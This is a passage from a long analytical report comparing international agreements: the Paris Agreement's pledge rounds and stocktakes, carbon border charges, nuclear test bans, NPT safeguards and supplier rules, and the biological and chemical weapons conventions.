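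Under the Paris Agreement, no party has a legal duty to reach the number in its pledge. Each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last, but lawyers long disputed whether this wording was binding because the drafters avoided "shall". In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice treated progression as an obligation and held that governments do not have unlimited discretion over what they pledge. But no one can reject a weak pledge, and the treaty's compliance committee is "non-punitive".

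A global review of progress, called the stocktake, takes place every five years, two years before the next pledges are due. Governments should therefore know how far they have fallen short when they decide what to promise. The first stocktake ended in December 2023 with a call to move away from fossil fuels and, by 2030, to triple renewable capacity and double the rate of energy efficiency improvements.

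The drafters of the Paris Agreement did not make targets legally binding, partly because a binding American target would have needed the consent of a Senate that was certain to refuse. President Obama's negotiators insisted that rich countries "should", not "shall", set economy-wide targets, which let Obama join on his own authority. The agreement took effect in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption, with both the United States and China as parties. But later presidents could also leave on their own authority. The United States withdrew in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and withdrew again in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention, which had never set a binding limit on American emissions.

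### What the pledges add up to

Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates the emissions and warming that would result if governments kept their pledges, and if they only continued the policies they have in force. *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), estimates how fast energy-related carbon dioxide emissions would change each year. The table shows these estimates beside UNEP's figures for the three rounds. The temperatures are for 2100, compared with pre-industrial times.

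| Round of pledges | 2030 emissions if kept (billion tonnes) | Warming if kept | Warming on policies in force | Yearly change in energy emissions if kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 54 to 56 | 3 to 3.5°C | just below 4°C | +0.6% |
| 2021 | 50 to 52 | 2.6 to 2.7°C | 2.8°C | about −1% |
| 2025 and 2026 | 54 to 55 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C | +0.4% |

The second round was clearly stronger than the first, but the third was not stronger than the second. If states also met their pledges that are conditional on foreign aid, the IEA's figure for the latest round would be a fall of 0.3 percent a year, still a smaller fall than the 2021 round implied. The American exit explains part of the difference, since the latest figures leave out American targets. UNEP has also revised its estimates of past emissions, so the totals for 2030 are not strictly comparable between reports.

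A state can satisfy the progression rule and still slow its emissions cuts, because a deeper cut with a later deadline may need less effort per year. *The new NDCs for 2035*, by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, reports that the new pledges leave a larger gap to the Paris goals in 2035 than the previous ones left in 2030. Group of 20 governments could have narrowed the gap by raising their 2030 targets, but none had done so by the time of UNEP's 2025 report (Tandon and Keating, *UNEP*, 2025).

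UNEP's newest report estimates that fully implementing the pledges would cut 2035 emissions to 11 to 15 percent below the 2025 level of 58.4 billion tonnes, or to about 50 to 52 billion. Its summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), says a 24 percent cut is needed to keep warming below 2°C, and a 45 percent cut to bring it back to 1.5°C by the end of the century after a temporary excess. The UN climate secretariat's synthesis of 154 countries' pledges, published in October 2026, projects a smaller cut of 6 percent from the 2019 level, or 9 percent with the conditional pledges (Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*). A year earlier the secretariat had projected 10 percent, but it had to guess at many missing pledges and still counted the American one.

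The gap between pledges and policies has narrowed, partly for bad reasons. In 2025 UNEP found that emissions in 2030 were on course to exceed governments' unconditional pledges by 5 billion tonnes, and noted that the excess would shrink by about 2 billion once the United States left the Paris Agreement. The excess would shrink because the American pledge would no longer count, and American emissions would not fall as a result.

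Some of the other pledges require nothing, so they have no depth in the sense used earlier. UNEP expects Turkey and Russia to cut emissions faster than they have promised. When a country's target is weaker than its existing policies, the research group Climate Action Tracker ignores the target and uses the policies instead, according to its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

### The agreement or cheaper technology

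Projected warming has fallen substantially since 2015, from just below 4°C to 2.8°C on policies in force. UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a "pivotal" part in this fall. The hosts of the November 2026 summit went further and put forward a draft text declaring that the agreement "is working" (UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026)), but summit hosts can be expected to say that.

UNEP also reports that since 2015 solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels more slowly than expected. The forecasters knew that governments had just adopted a climate treaty, so the surprise must have come largely from something else. Much of it came from the falling price of solar panels, driven by German subsidies from 2000 and later by Chinese mass production. Those were national policies, some older than the Paris Agreement and some mainly about industry. The agreement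 may have encouraged others to buy the panels, but a comparison of warming projections cannot separate the two effects. Changes in method also distort the comparison, and accounted for 0.1°C of the 0.3°C improvement that UNEP reported in 2025.

Climate Action Tracker's series fits neither explanation well. Its projection of warming under current policies was 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024 and is now 2.7°C, even though clean technology kept getting cheaper in those years and governments went through another round of pledges. The group attributes this to reversals in some countries cancelling out progress in others. Growth in actual emissions has slowed, however, from 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Emissions were roughly flat in 2025, though UNEP thinks it too early to call that a peak.

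### Late pledges and a failed summit

Governments have not treated even the procedural duties as urgent. About 95 percent missed the February 2025 deadline for the third round of pledges. According to the UN Development Programme (UNDP), 128 parties had submitted pledges by the end of that year, but more than 50 had put theirs off until 2026, and India and Argentina were among those that had not submitted. The total reached 167 by 18 November 2026. The stocktake seems to have had little influence on what the pledges contain. Only a third of the plans submitted by September 2025 expressed support for the move away from fossil fuels that all parties had endorsed two years earlier.

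The American withdrawal has had a modest effect on projections so far, with UNEP attributing roughly 0.1°C of extra warming to it. American emissions were already rising before the withdrawal took effect. They grew by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, as demand for electricity increased and coal power recovered (ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026)).

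The annual summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 ran two days over and was the first since Copenhagen to end without a cover decision, the political text that sums up what the parties have agreed. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames a group of oil exporters, led by Saudi Arabia and joined by Russia, that blocked any mention of fossil fuels. More than 130 parties, including the European Union and many developing countries, then refused to adopt a text that omitted them. The Third World Network, an advocacy group close to developing-country governments, blames the Union for threatening to walk out. According to its account, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance.

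In both accounts, either side could block a result. The parties have never adopted a rule on voting, and their rules of procedure are still formally a draft, so they decide by consensus. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, two-thirds of the parties can tighten limits for all. The parties at Antalya also failed to agree on what future pledges should contain and on how to change the way they make decisions, and both items passed automatically to the next summit.

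Smaller groups went ahead without the rest. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that around 80 countries signed a pledge for electricity to supply 35 percent of final energy use by 2035, and that coalitions formed around plans to move away from fossil fuels. Both the pledge and the plans are voluntary.

### Did the pledges prepare the ground?

In 2020 the political scientist Thomas Hale made the case for weak universal pledges under the name "catalytic cooperation". He argued that climate policy differs from the textbook free-rider problem because a country that cuts emissions also gets cleaner air and new industries, governments vary a great deal in how much they want to do, and each wind farm or battery factory makes the next one cheaper. Willing countries can therefore start first, and reluctant ones will join once action has become cheap. On this view, the agreement should get every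 state to pledge something, publish the results and repeat the exercise, and penalties at the start would only keep states away.

David Victor, in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011), blamed the universal talks themselves. He argued that when nearly 200 governments negotiate together, states promise what they already expect to achieve, and the annual meetings give an impression of progress. He wanted the dozen or so largest emitters to bargain among themselves, each offering to do more if the others did, and to admit other states later. Scott Barrett objected that neither Kyoto nor a system of pledges punishes states that stay out or fall short. He and Astrid Dannenberg tested pledge and review in a laboratory game in which players contributed money to avoid a shared loss. Reviewing the players' performance raised their pledges but had little effect on their contributions.

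For the first two decades the evidence mostly favours Victor and Barrett. Emissions grew steadily while negotiators moved from an aim to targets and back to pledges. The slower growth since 2016 fits Hale's account of falling costs, but it gives weaker support to his view of what the agreement contributes. If repeated pledging made pledges stronger, each round should be stronger than the last. The 2021 round was stronger, but it came after the United States had rejoined under a new president and the European Union had raised its own target. The next round had no such outside push, and its pledges were no stronger, although clean energy was cheaper than ever.

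### Carbon clubs and the European border charge

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed starting instead with a narrow agreement, a "climate club" whose members would set a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff of a few percent on all imports from non-members. Non-members could be denied tariff-free trade, though not the benefits of cleaner air. Without the tariff, no coalition in Nordhaus's model that made more than minimal cuts was stable, because each member did better by leaving. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a small tariff was enough to bring in most of the world. At $100 a tonne, tariffs of that size no longer held a large club together, since paying them cost less than joining. He also assumed that governments would rewrite trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation.

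No government has tried this. The Group of Seven rich democracies launched a Climate Club in 2022, which has more than 30 members but no common carbon price and no tariff.

The European Union's carbon market is the nearest real case of a strong, narrow climate agreement. It opened in 2005 to help the Union meet its Kyoto target, so the broad treaty helped to produce this stricter regional one. Power stations and heavy industry must hold a permit for each tonne they emit, and the supply of permits shrinks every year. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the market cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, when permits were still cheap.

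The Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism extends the price to some imports. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge based on the European carbon price, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. A foreign government can therefore collect the money itself by pricing carbon. This is a much milder incentive than Nordhaus's tariff, since it applies to only a few of a country's exports.

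Several other governments are adopting border charges or carbon markets. Britain plans its own border charge from January 2027. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. Brazil passed a law to create a carbon market in 2024, Turkey did the same in 2025, and India is setting one up. The timing, and China's choice of industries, suggest that the European charge had some influence. It was not the only cause, since China's market opened in 2021 and its planners had always meant to widen it. Carbon prices outside Europe are also much lower, so governments have been readier to adopt carbon pricing than to match Europe's strictness.

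Russia challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization in 2025, and at Antalya many developing countries objected that the Union had imposed this trade measure on them without their agreement.

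## Nuclear test bans, safeguards and supplier rules

Governments considered the strictest nuclear rules first. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control uranium and all dangerous nuclear activity, and the Americans would later give up their bombs. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance and refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and those that discuss the plan mostly treat its failure as a warning. Governments then wrote separate, narrower rules on tests, the spread of weapons and exports.

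### The partial test ban of 1963

By the mid-1950s fallout from nuclear tests had reached every region of the world, and public alarm drew governments into talks on a complete ban. The talks stalled over verification for eight years. Instruments could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. By early 1963 they were asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviets were offering two or three. The two governments and Britain then dropped underground tests from the ban and finished a treaty in less than two weeks.

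The 1963 treaty, reprinted in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows underground tests if no radioactive debris crosses a border. It does not provide for inspectors, because each side could detect the other's banned tests from outside the other's territory.

The three founders never tested above ground again, so the treaty worked well against fallout, but it did not reduce testing. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 2,056 tests since 1945, about 70 percent of them after 1963. The world averaged 45 tests a year from 1951 to 1962 and 58 a year from 1964 to 1984, nearly all of the later ones underground. Rules with a narrow subject usually have this weakness, because the activity can continue in forms they don't cover. Public pressure for a complete ban also faded once fallout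 declined.

France and China refused to sign, and all 23 of China's atmospheric tests came after the treaty. Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice in 1973, and France moved its tests underground after 1974. China stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1980.

In the treaty, the three founders said they were "determined to continue negotiations" towards a complete ban, but they also gave themselves each a veto over amendments. When other members proposed in 1988 to extend the treaty to underground tests, the United States opposed the change, and it failed.

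### The complete ban and its 44 states

Testing had nearly stopped before negotiators wrote the second treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992. Talks on the CTBT opened in January 1994. The end of the Cold War explains these countries' moratoria better than the treaty does.

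The negotiations did add something, since China was still testing and France started again in 1995. Johnson (2009), who followed the talks, reports in *Unfinished Business* that all five established nuclear powers wanted exceptions. Some wanted to allow very small explosions and others safety tests or "peaceful" explosions, and they could not agree on which. Boycotts and demonstrations against the French tests then persuaded President Clinton to support a ban with no exceptions, and the others followed. France and China each carried out their last test in 1996. Johnson advocates disarmament and may give protesters too much credit, but the treaty was stricter than any of the five had wanted at the start.

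The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it. These states took part in the negotiations and had power or research reactors at the time, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. Britain, China and Russia in particular did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India objected to the ratification requirement and to the lack of a timetable for nuclear disarmament, according to the UN disarmament office's *History of the Treaty*. It blocked consensus in the negotiating body, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

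Thirty-five of the 44 have ratified. The other nine are the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. In all, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

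India had proposed instead that any 65 ratifications be enough to bring the treaty into force, according to The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*. Based on the dates in the Arms Control Association's list, the 65th ratification came before the end of 2000, and Britain, France and Russia were already among the 65. Under India's rule the treaty would have been in force for about 25 years, though without the United States or China. But China, Russia and Britain may have signed only because of the clause, in which case a looser rule would have produced a treaty with fewer of the states that mattered.

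Nuclear testing nearly stopped even though the CTBT has not entered into force. Since September 1996 only India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, six times between 2006 and 2017, are known to have tested, and none of them had signed the treaty. The five established powers had carried out 2,045 of the 2,056 tests. They had decades of data and could maintain their weapons with computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, so they gave up less than the newcomers would have. Signing the treaty also obliges them not to defeat its purpose. Since 1996 a provisional organisation in Vienna has built a monitoring network for the treaty, which works better than its designers expected, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

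The organisation cannot inspect a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force. This year the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site. The seismic data are inconclusive, and nobody has the right to inspect the site. President Trump has also accused Russia of testing, and both countries deny the accusations. In October 2025 Trump ordered American testing to resume "on an equal basis", but by September 2026 it had not resumed.

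### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent that, and in 1967 they presented identical draft treaties. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that such a treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw a common interest in stopping the spread.

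The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, with no deadline.

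The Non-Proliferation Treaty's main duty, not to acquire nuclear weapons, required no real change from most members because they could not have built a bomb, but it was a substantial commitment for West Germany, Japan, Italy and Sweden. About 190 states are now parties, including France and China, which joined only in 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, though American security guarantees to allies account for part of this. States with no interest in the bomb are also the most likely to join the treaty. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this and still found that membership made a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

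The non-nuclear states refused to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1968, so the treaty required a conference, 25 years after taking effect, to decide whether to extend it. In May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, without a vote. The nuclear powers promised a complete test ban by 1996, and the conference called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but the Middle Eastern zone still does not exist. By agreeing to the extension, the non-nuclear states gave up the deadline, which had been their best source of leverage.

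Since then they have had only the review conferences, held about every five years, which make decisions by consensus. The conference of April and May 2026 ended without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), American delegates insisted on a sentence stating that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international inspection. Russia had blocked the 2022 document over its occupation of a Ukrainian power plant, and the United States had blocked the 2015 one over the Middle Eastern zone. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conferences should stop concentrating on regional disputes.

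The conference president called a third failure "disastrous", but review conferences have never made the treaty's duties stricter. Stricter rules have come from exporters and from the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out inspections. Amending the treaty would require the approval of all five nuclear powers and every member of that board, and no amendment has ever passed.

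### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The IAEA wrote its standard inspection agreement for NPT members in the early 1970s. West Germany and Japan were building large nuclear industries and wanted inspectors to disturb them as little as possible. Each state therefore declared its nuclear material, and inspectors checked that none had gone missing, normally visiting only agreed points in declared buildings. The agreement let the agency ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but before 1991 the agency had never used this power to look for undeclared activity.

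Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969. Through the 1980s inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place, which showed only that Iraq had not diverted what it had declared. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Part of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter before the war.

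In 1992 the board affirmed that the agency could look for undeclared material, and required states to report new facilities as soon as they decided to build them. Samples from North Korea soon suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and in 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two waste sites. North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. The agency's staff then divided their reforms into those they could carry out under existing agreements, such as taking swabs inside declared plants, and those that needed new legal authority. The board approved the second group in May 1997 as a model Additional Protocol.

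| | Standard agreement | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, fuel research, manufacture of key equipment, and exports of it |
| Where inspectors may go | Agreed points in declared plants; elsewhere only by special inspection | Any building on a nuclear site, other declared places, and places the agency names for sampling |
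| Usual notice | One day to one week | 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting |

The state may shield commercial or military secrets during a visit, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. The protocol led South Korea to disclose in 2004, as it prepared its first declaration, that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium four years earlier.

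The protocol is voluntary, however, so the states that inspectors would most like to examine are free to refuse it. It is in force in about 140 states, but Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have long declined it. Iran applied it without ratifying it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times when its dispute with Western governments worsened.

### The exporters' club

India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. India had not joined the NPT, so the test broke no treaty promise. The following year the United States invited six other exporters to secret talks in London: the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. An informal group suited them partly because France, a major seller, was then outside the NPT. In 1978 the Nuclear Suppliers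 Group, which by then had 15 members, published guidelines on what its members would sell and on what conditions. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each member applies them through its own export laws.

The members could influence many countries outside the group because so few countries could build a reactor or an enrichment plant. Buyers had to accept the members' conditions even if they had never agreed to them in a negotiation. The United States also applied more direct pressure in the late 1970s, when it persuaded France to abandon sales of plutonium-extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

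The group then did not meet for 13 years. In that period Iraq bought much of its equipment from Western companies, and Pakistan built an enrichment plant with European parts. After the Iraqi discoveries the members added a list of dual-use goods, industrial equipment that can also be used in a weapons programme. In 1992 they also agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to states that accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, not just the imported ones. States outside the NPT therefore had to accept one of the treaty's duties as a condition of trade. The group now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004.

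Supplier controls work only while the members are the main suppliers. In 2003 and 2004 investigators exposed a network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which had sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Some of the parts came from a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the group. In April 2004 the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to control exports of such goods. This extended to all states the outline of a rule that had begun with seven exporters.

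In 2008 the United States, the group's strongest member, sought an exception to the rule for India, with which it wanted closer relations. It asked the group, then 45 states, to let members sell India reactors and fuel for civilian use. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted for weeks. India repeated its promise not to test, agreed to put its civilian reactors under inspection, and kept its weapons and military plants. The group approved the exception in September. China then went ahead with two more reactors for Pakistan, arguing that an older contract covered them.

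The exemption gave a state that had stayed outside the NPT much of the benefit that the treaty promised members for renouncing nuclear weapons. It also removed a means of putting pressure on India. Oxford Research Group's *Reviewing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty at 20* points out that the United States and Australia could have made their nuclear deals with India depend on progress towards the CTBT, but did not.

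### A strict ban that no nuclear-armed state has joined

The United States and Russia have meanwhile let the limits on their own nuclear arsenals lapse. New START, the last treaty restricting those arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

In July 2017, 122 states, frustrated over disarmament, adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It bans members from making, owning, threatening to use or hosting nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021, and 101 states have joined or are joining, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them, nor are the allies that rely on American weapons, such as Japan, Australia and the NATO countries.

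The treaty is very strict and has changed little, because nearly all its members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. At its first review conference, which ended in early December, the members agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026)). They also adopted a joint declaration, which the NPT's members had failed to do in May, but agreement is easier without the states that would have to disarm. Supporters say the treaty is meant to make the weapons shameful over decades, so that voters and investors turn against them. Five years is too short to test that, but so far the nuclear-armed states have been building up their arsenals.

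### Scandal, American pressure and the text

The rules may have grown stronger because of scandals and American pressure, with little help from the original treaty. The dates support much of this. The suppliers met a year after India's test, the inspection reforms began within a year of the discoveries in Iraq, and Resolution 1540 followed the exposure of Khan's network by a few months. The suppliers held no meetings in the quiet years between scandals.

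American interests also helped decide which scandals led to new rules. During the 1980s Washington knew a good deal about Pakistan's enrichment work but kept sending aid, because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and no new rule followed. In 2008 the United States used its influence to loosen a rule it had helped create, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement for safeguards on all nuclear facilities.

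After each scandal, governments' options depended on the treaty text. In 1974 India had made no promise under the NPT, so exporters could only restrict their own sales. Iraq had promised not to build a bomb and to declare all its nuclear material, so the IAEA's board could treat Iraq's secret work as a breach and the lack of inspections as a fault in the agency's own system. The board found half the remedy in agreements that states had already signed. Since 1970 the NPT had also required its members to attach safeguards to nuclear exports, and the suppliers' conditions grew out of that duty.

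American pressure also has limits. In 2004 President Bush asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to refuse civilian nuclear equipment to any state without the Additional Protocol, but the group never adopted this as a general rule. The test ban fits the theory worst, because the United States was among the governments that initially wanted exceptions. Public protest made the ban complete, and the 1995 bargain had set a deadline for it. The US Senate then did as much as any government to keep it from taking effect.

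## Biological and chemical weapons

Biological and chemical weapons shared one treaty for almost fifty years before governments separated them. The chemical convention now has a staff of about 500, and its inspectors have watched states destroy all their declared stocks. The biological convention has no inspectors, and its support office, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), reports having four staff. Both conventions grew out of the same weak treaty and have nearly the same members, so they make a better comparison than most pairs of treaties, though the weapons also differ.

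### A ban on first use

Gas caused more than a million casualties in the First World War. In 1922 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty against using it, but France refused to ratify because it objected to the treaty's submarine clauses, and the treaty never took effect.

The next attempt began in May 1925 at a League of Nations conference on the arms trade, where the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. As Zanders (2025) recounts in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, states without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them without gas while the producers kept theirs. The delegates decided to ban the use of gas instead. They borrowed wording from the 1922 treaty and, at Poland's request, extended the ban to bacteriological warfare.

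The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, is barely a page long. It banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but only between its parties, and states could still develop, make and store them. Many parties also entered reservations under which the ban would no longer protect an enemy that broke it or whose allies did. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, concludes that these reservations made the Protocol an agreement not to use the weapons first.

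### Settling the easier subject

After 1945 governments discussed biological and chemical weapons together and made no progress. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. The Soviet Union objected that the Geneva Protocol had covered both, and warned that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race.

According to the U.S. Department of State's history of the negotiations, the United States replied that armies had used chemical weapons in modern war and that many kept them to deter attack. They would not give up these weapons without reliable assurance that others had done the same. Biological weapons presented "less intractable problems", and Washington saw no reason to delay a ban on them until states had solved the problems of chemical weapons.

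President Nixon had already made a ban on biological weapons easier to negotiate. In November 1969 he unconditionally renounced all methods of biological warfare, but only the first use of lethal chemicals. His advisers thought germs too slow and unpredictable to be of much use to a country with nuclear weapons. In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its objection to a separate biological treaty, and by August the two governments had submitted identical drafts. The General Assembly commended the convention by 110 votes to none. France abstained because it thought the controls inadequate and feared that the text might weaken the Geneva Protocol's ban on gas. China called the convention a "sham" for leaving out chemical weapons.

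The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, make or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, and to destroy any they hold within nine months. The wording covers agents that nobody had discovered in 1972, but it makes a breach depend on purpose, which outsiders can't easily check. *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023) quotes an early conference document recording that the parties always meant to rely on national means of verification. A state that suspects another of a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the treaty's three depositaries, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain, each had a veto.

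The convention also committed its members to continue negotiating in good faith towards "early agreement" on chemical weapons. That agreement took another 21 years.

### The biological record

The Soviet Union broke the convention from the start. In the early 1970s it set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to hide work on weapons based on anthrax, plague and other diseases. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States accused Moscow of a breach, but nobody had the right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and agreed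 to exchange visits with the Americans and the British, but Russia never opened its military laboratories and the visits soon stopped.

The convention changed little in the two states that mattered most. The United States had given up its biological weapons more than two years before it signed, and the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history after it signed. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings for two decades, defends the treaty in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). He notes that biological weapons did not become widespread, although many commentators had feared they would, and gives the convention a major part of the credit. That is plausible, but governments also had other reasons to avoid these weapons. Germs can spread to the side that releases them, and those that wanted a deterrent had better options.

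In 1986, after Sverdlovsk, the members agreed to exchange annual reports on their high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks and, from 1991, past weapons programmes. The reports are a political commitment, and states face no penalty for failing to send one. The number of reports first passed 100 in 2023 and reached 113 in 2024, from about 60 percent of the 189 members, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). Even a complete set would not show whether states comply with the convention, because the forms ask for too little detail. Shearer, Potter and colleagues add in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* that the reports may be inaccurate, that hardly anyone analyses them and that many are not public. The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987 but disclosed nothing about its weapons.

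### The protocol that failed in 2001

In September 1994, after Yeltsin had admitted the Soviet programme, the members set up a group to negotiate a binding protocol. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had reduced a 343-page draft full of disputed wording to a 218-page compromise. It would have required states to declare their main biodefence sites and other relevant laboratories, accept visits to some of them chosen at random, and allow investigations of suspected breaches.

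On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and told the other delegations that no change could repair it. He argued that the visits would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that over 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part had just endorsed the text as the basis for a final decision. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, judges that the talks were still far from a regime that could give real confidence in compliance. Both accounts can be true because the chairman's text had wide support as a compromise, but compromise had also weakened the inspections, and Iran and several other countries still wanted the protocol to curb Western export controls on biological equipment.

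The group worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), several delegates wanted to go on without the United States. The supporters could also have left the group and signed a strict treaty among themselves, but a treaty without the world's largest biotechnology industry would have put their companies at a disadvantage and left out the laboratories that other governments most wanted to see.

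### The working group since 2022

The members did not return to verification formally until December 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. It covers seven subjects, from scientific advice to compliance, and also decides by consensus. It missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of the group's ninth session, in August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, either formally or in informal consultations. That figure overstates the progress, because no state is committed to any paragraph until every state accepts the whole report. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology remain deeply contested. Iran and Russia have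 raised the most objections.

The last session opens on 7 December 2026 and lasts five days. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the "whole process risks imploding". Even an agreement would bring only modest gains. The draft discussed in late 2025 would have created bodies for scientific review and technical aid, and a group to develop verification measures, but it would not have provided for inspections.

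American policy has moved a little. In September 2025 President Trump proposed an AI system to verify the convention, after the United States had opposed verification talks for more than two decades. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes the follow-up in Geneva that December, where officials listed ways AI could help governments fill in forms or screen DNA orders, but submitted no working paper and barely mentioned verification.

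### Twenty-one years to a chemical treaty

Chemical talks continued through the 1970s and 1980s, and verification was the main obstacle. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections almost anywhere. Few diplomats expected Moscow to accept, but it did in 1987, under Gorbachev. Iraq was meanwhile using mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran and against its own Kurds, and in March 1988 it killed up to 5,000 people in the town of Halabja. In 1990 the two superpowers agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. A year later President George H. W. Bush dropped American demands to keep a small reserve until every capable state had joined and to retain the right to retaliate.

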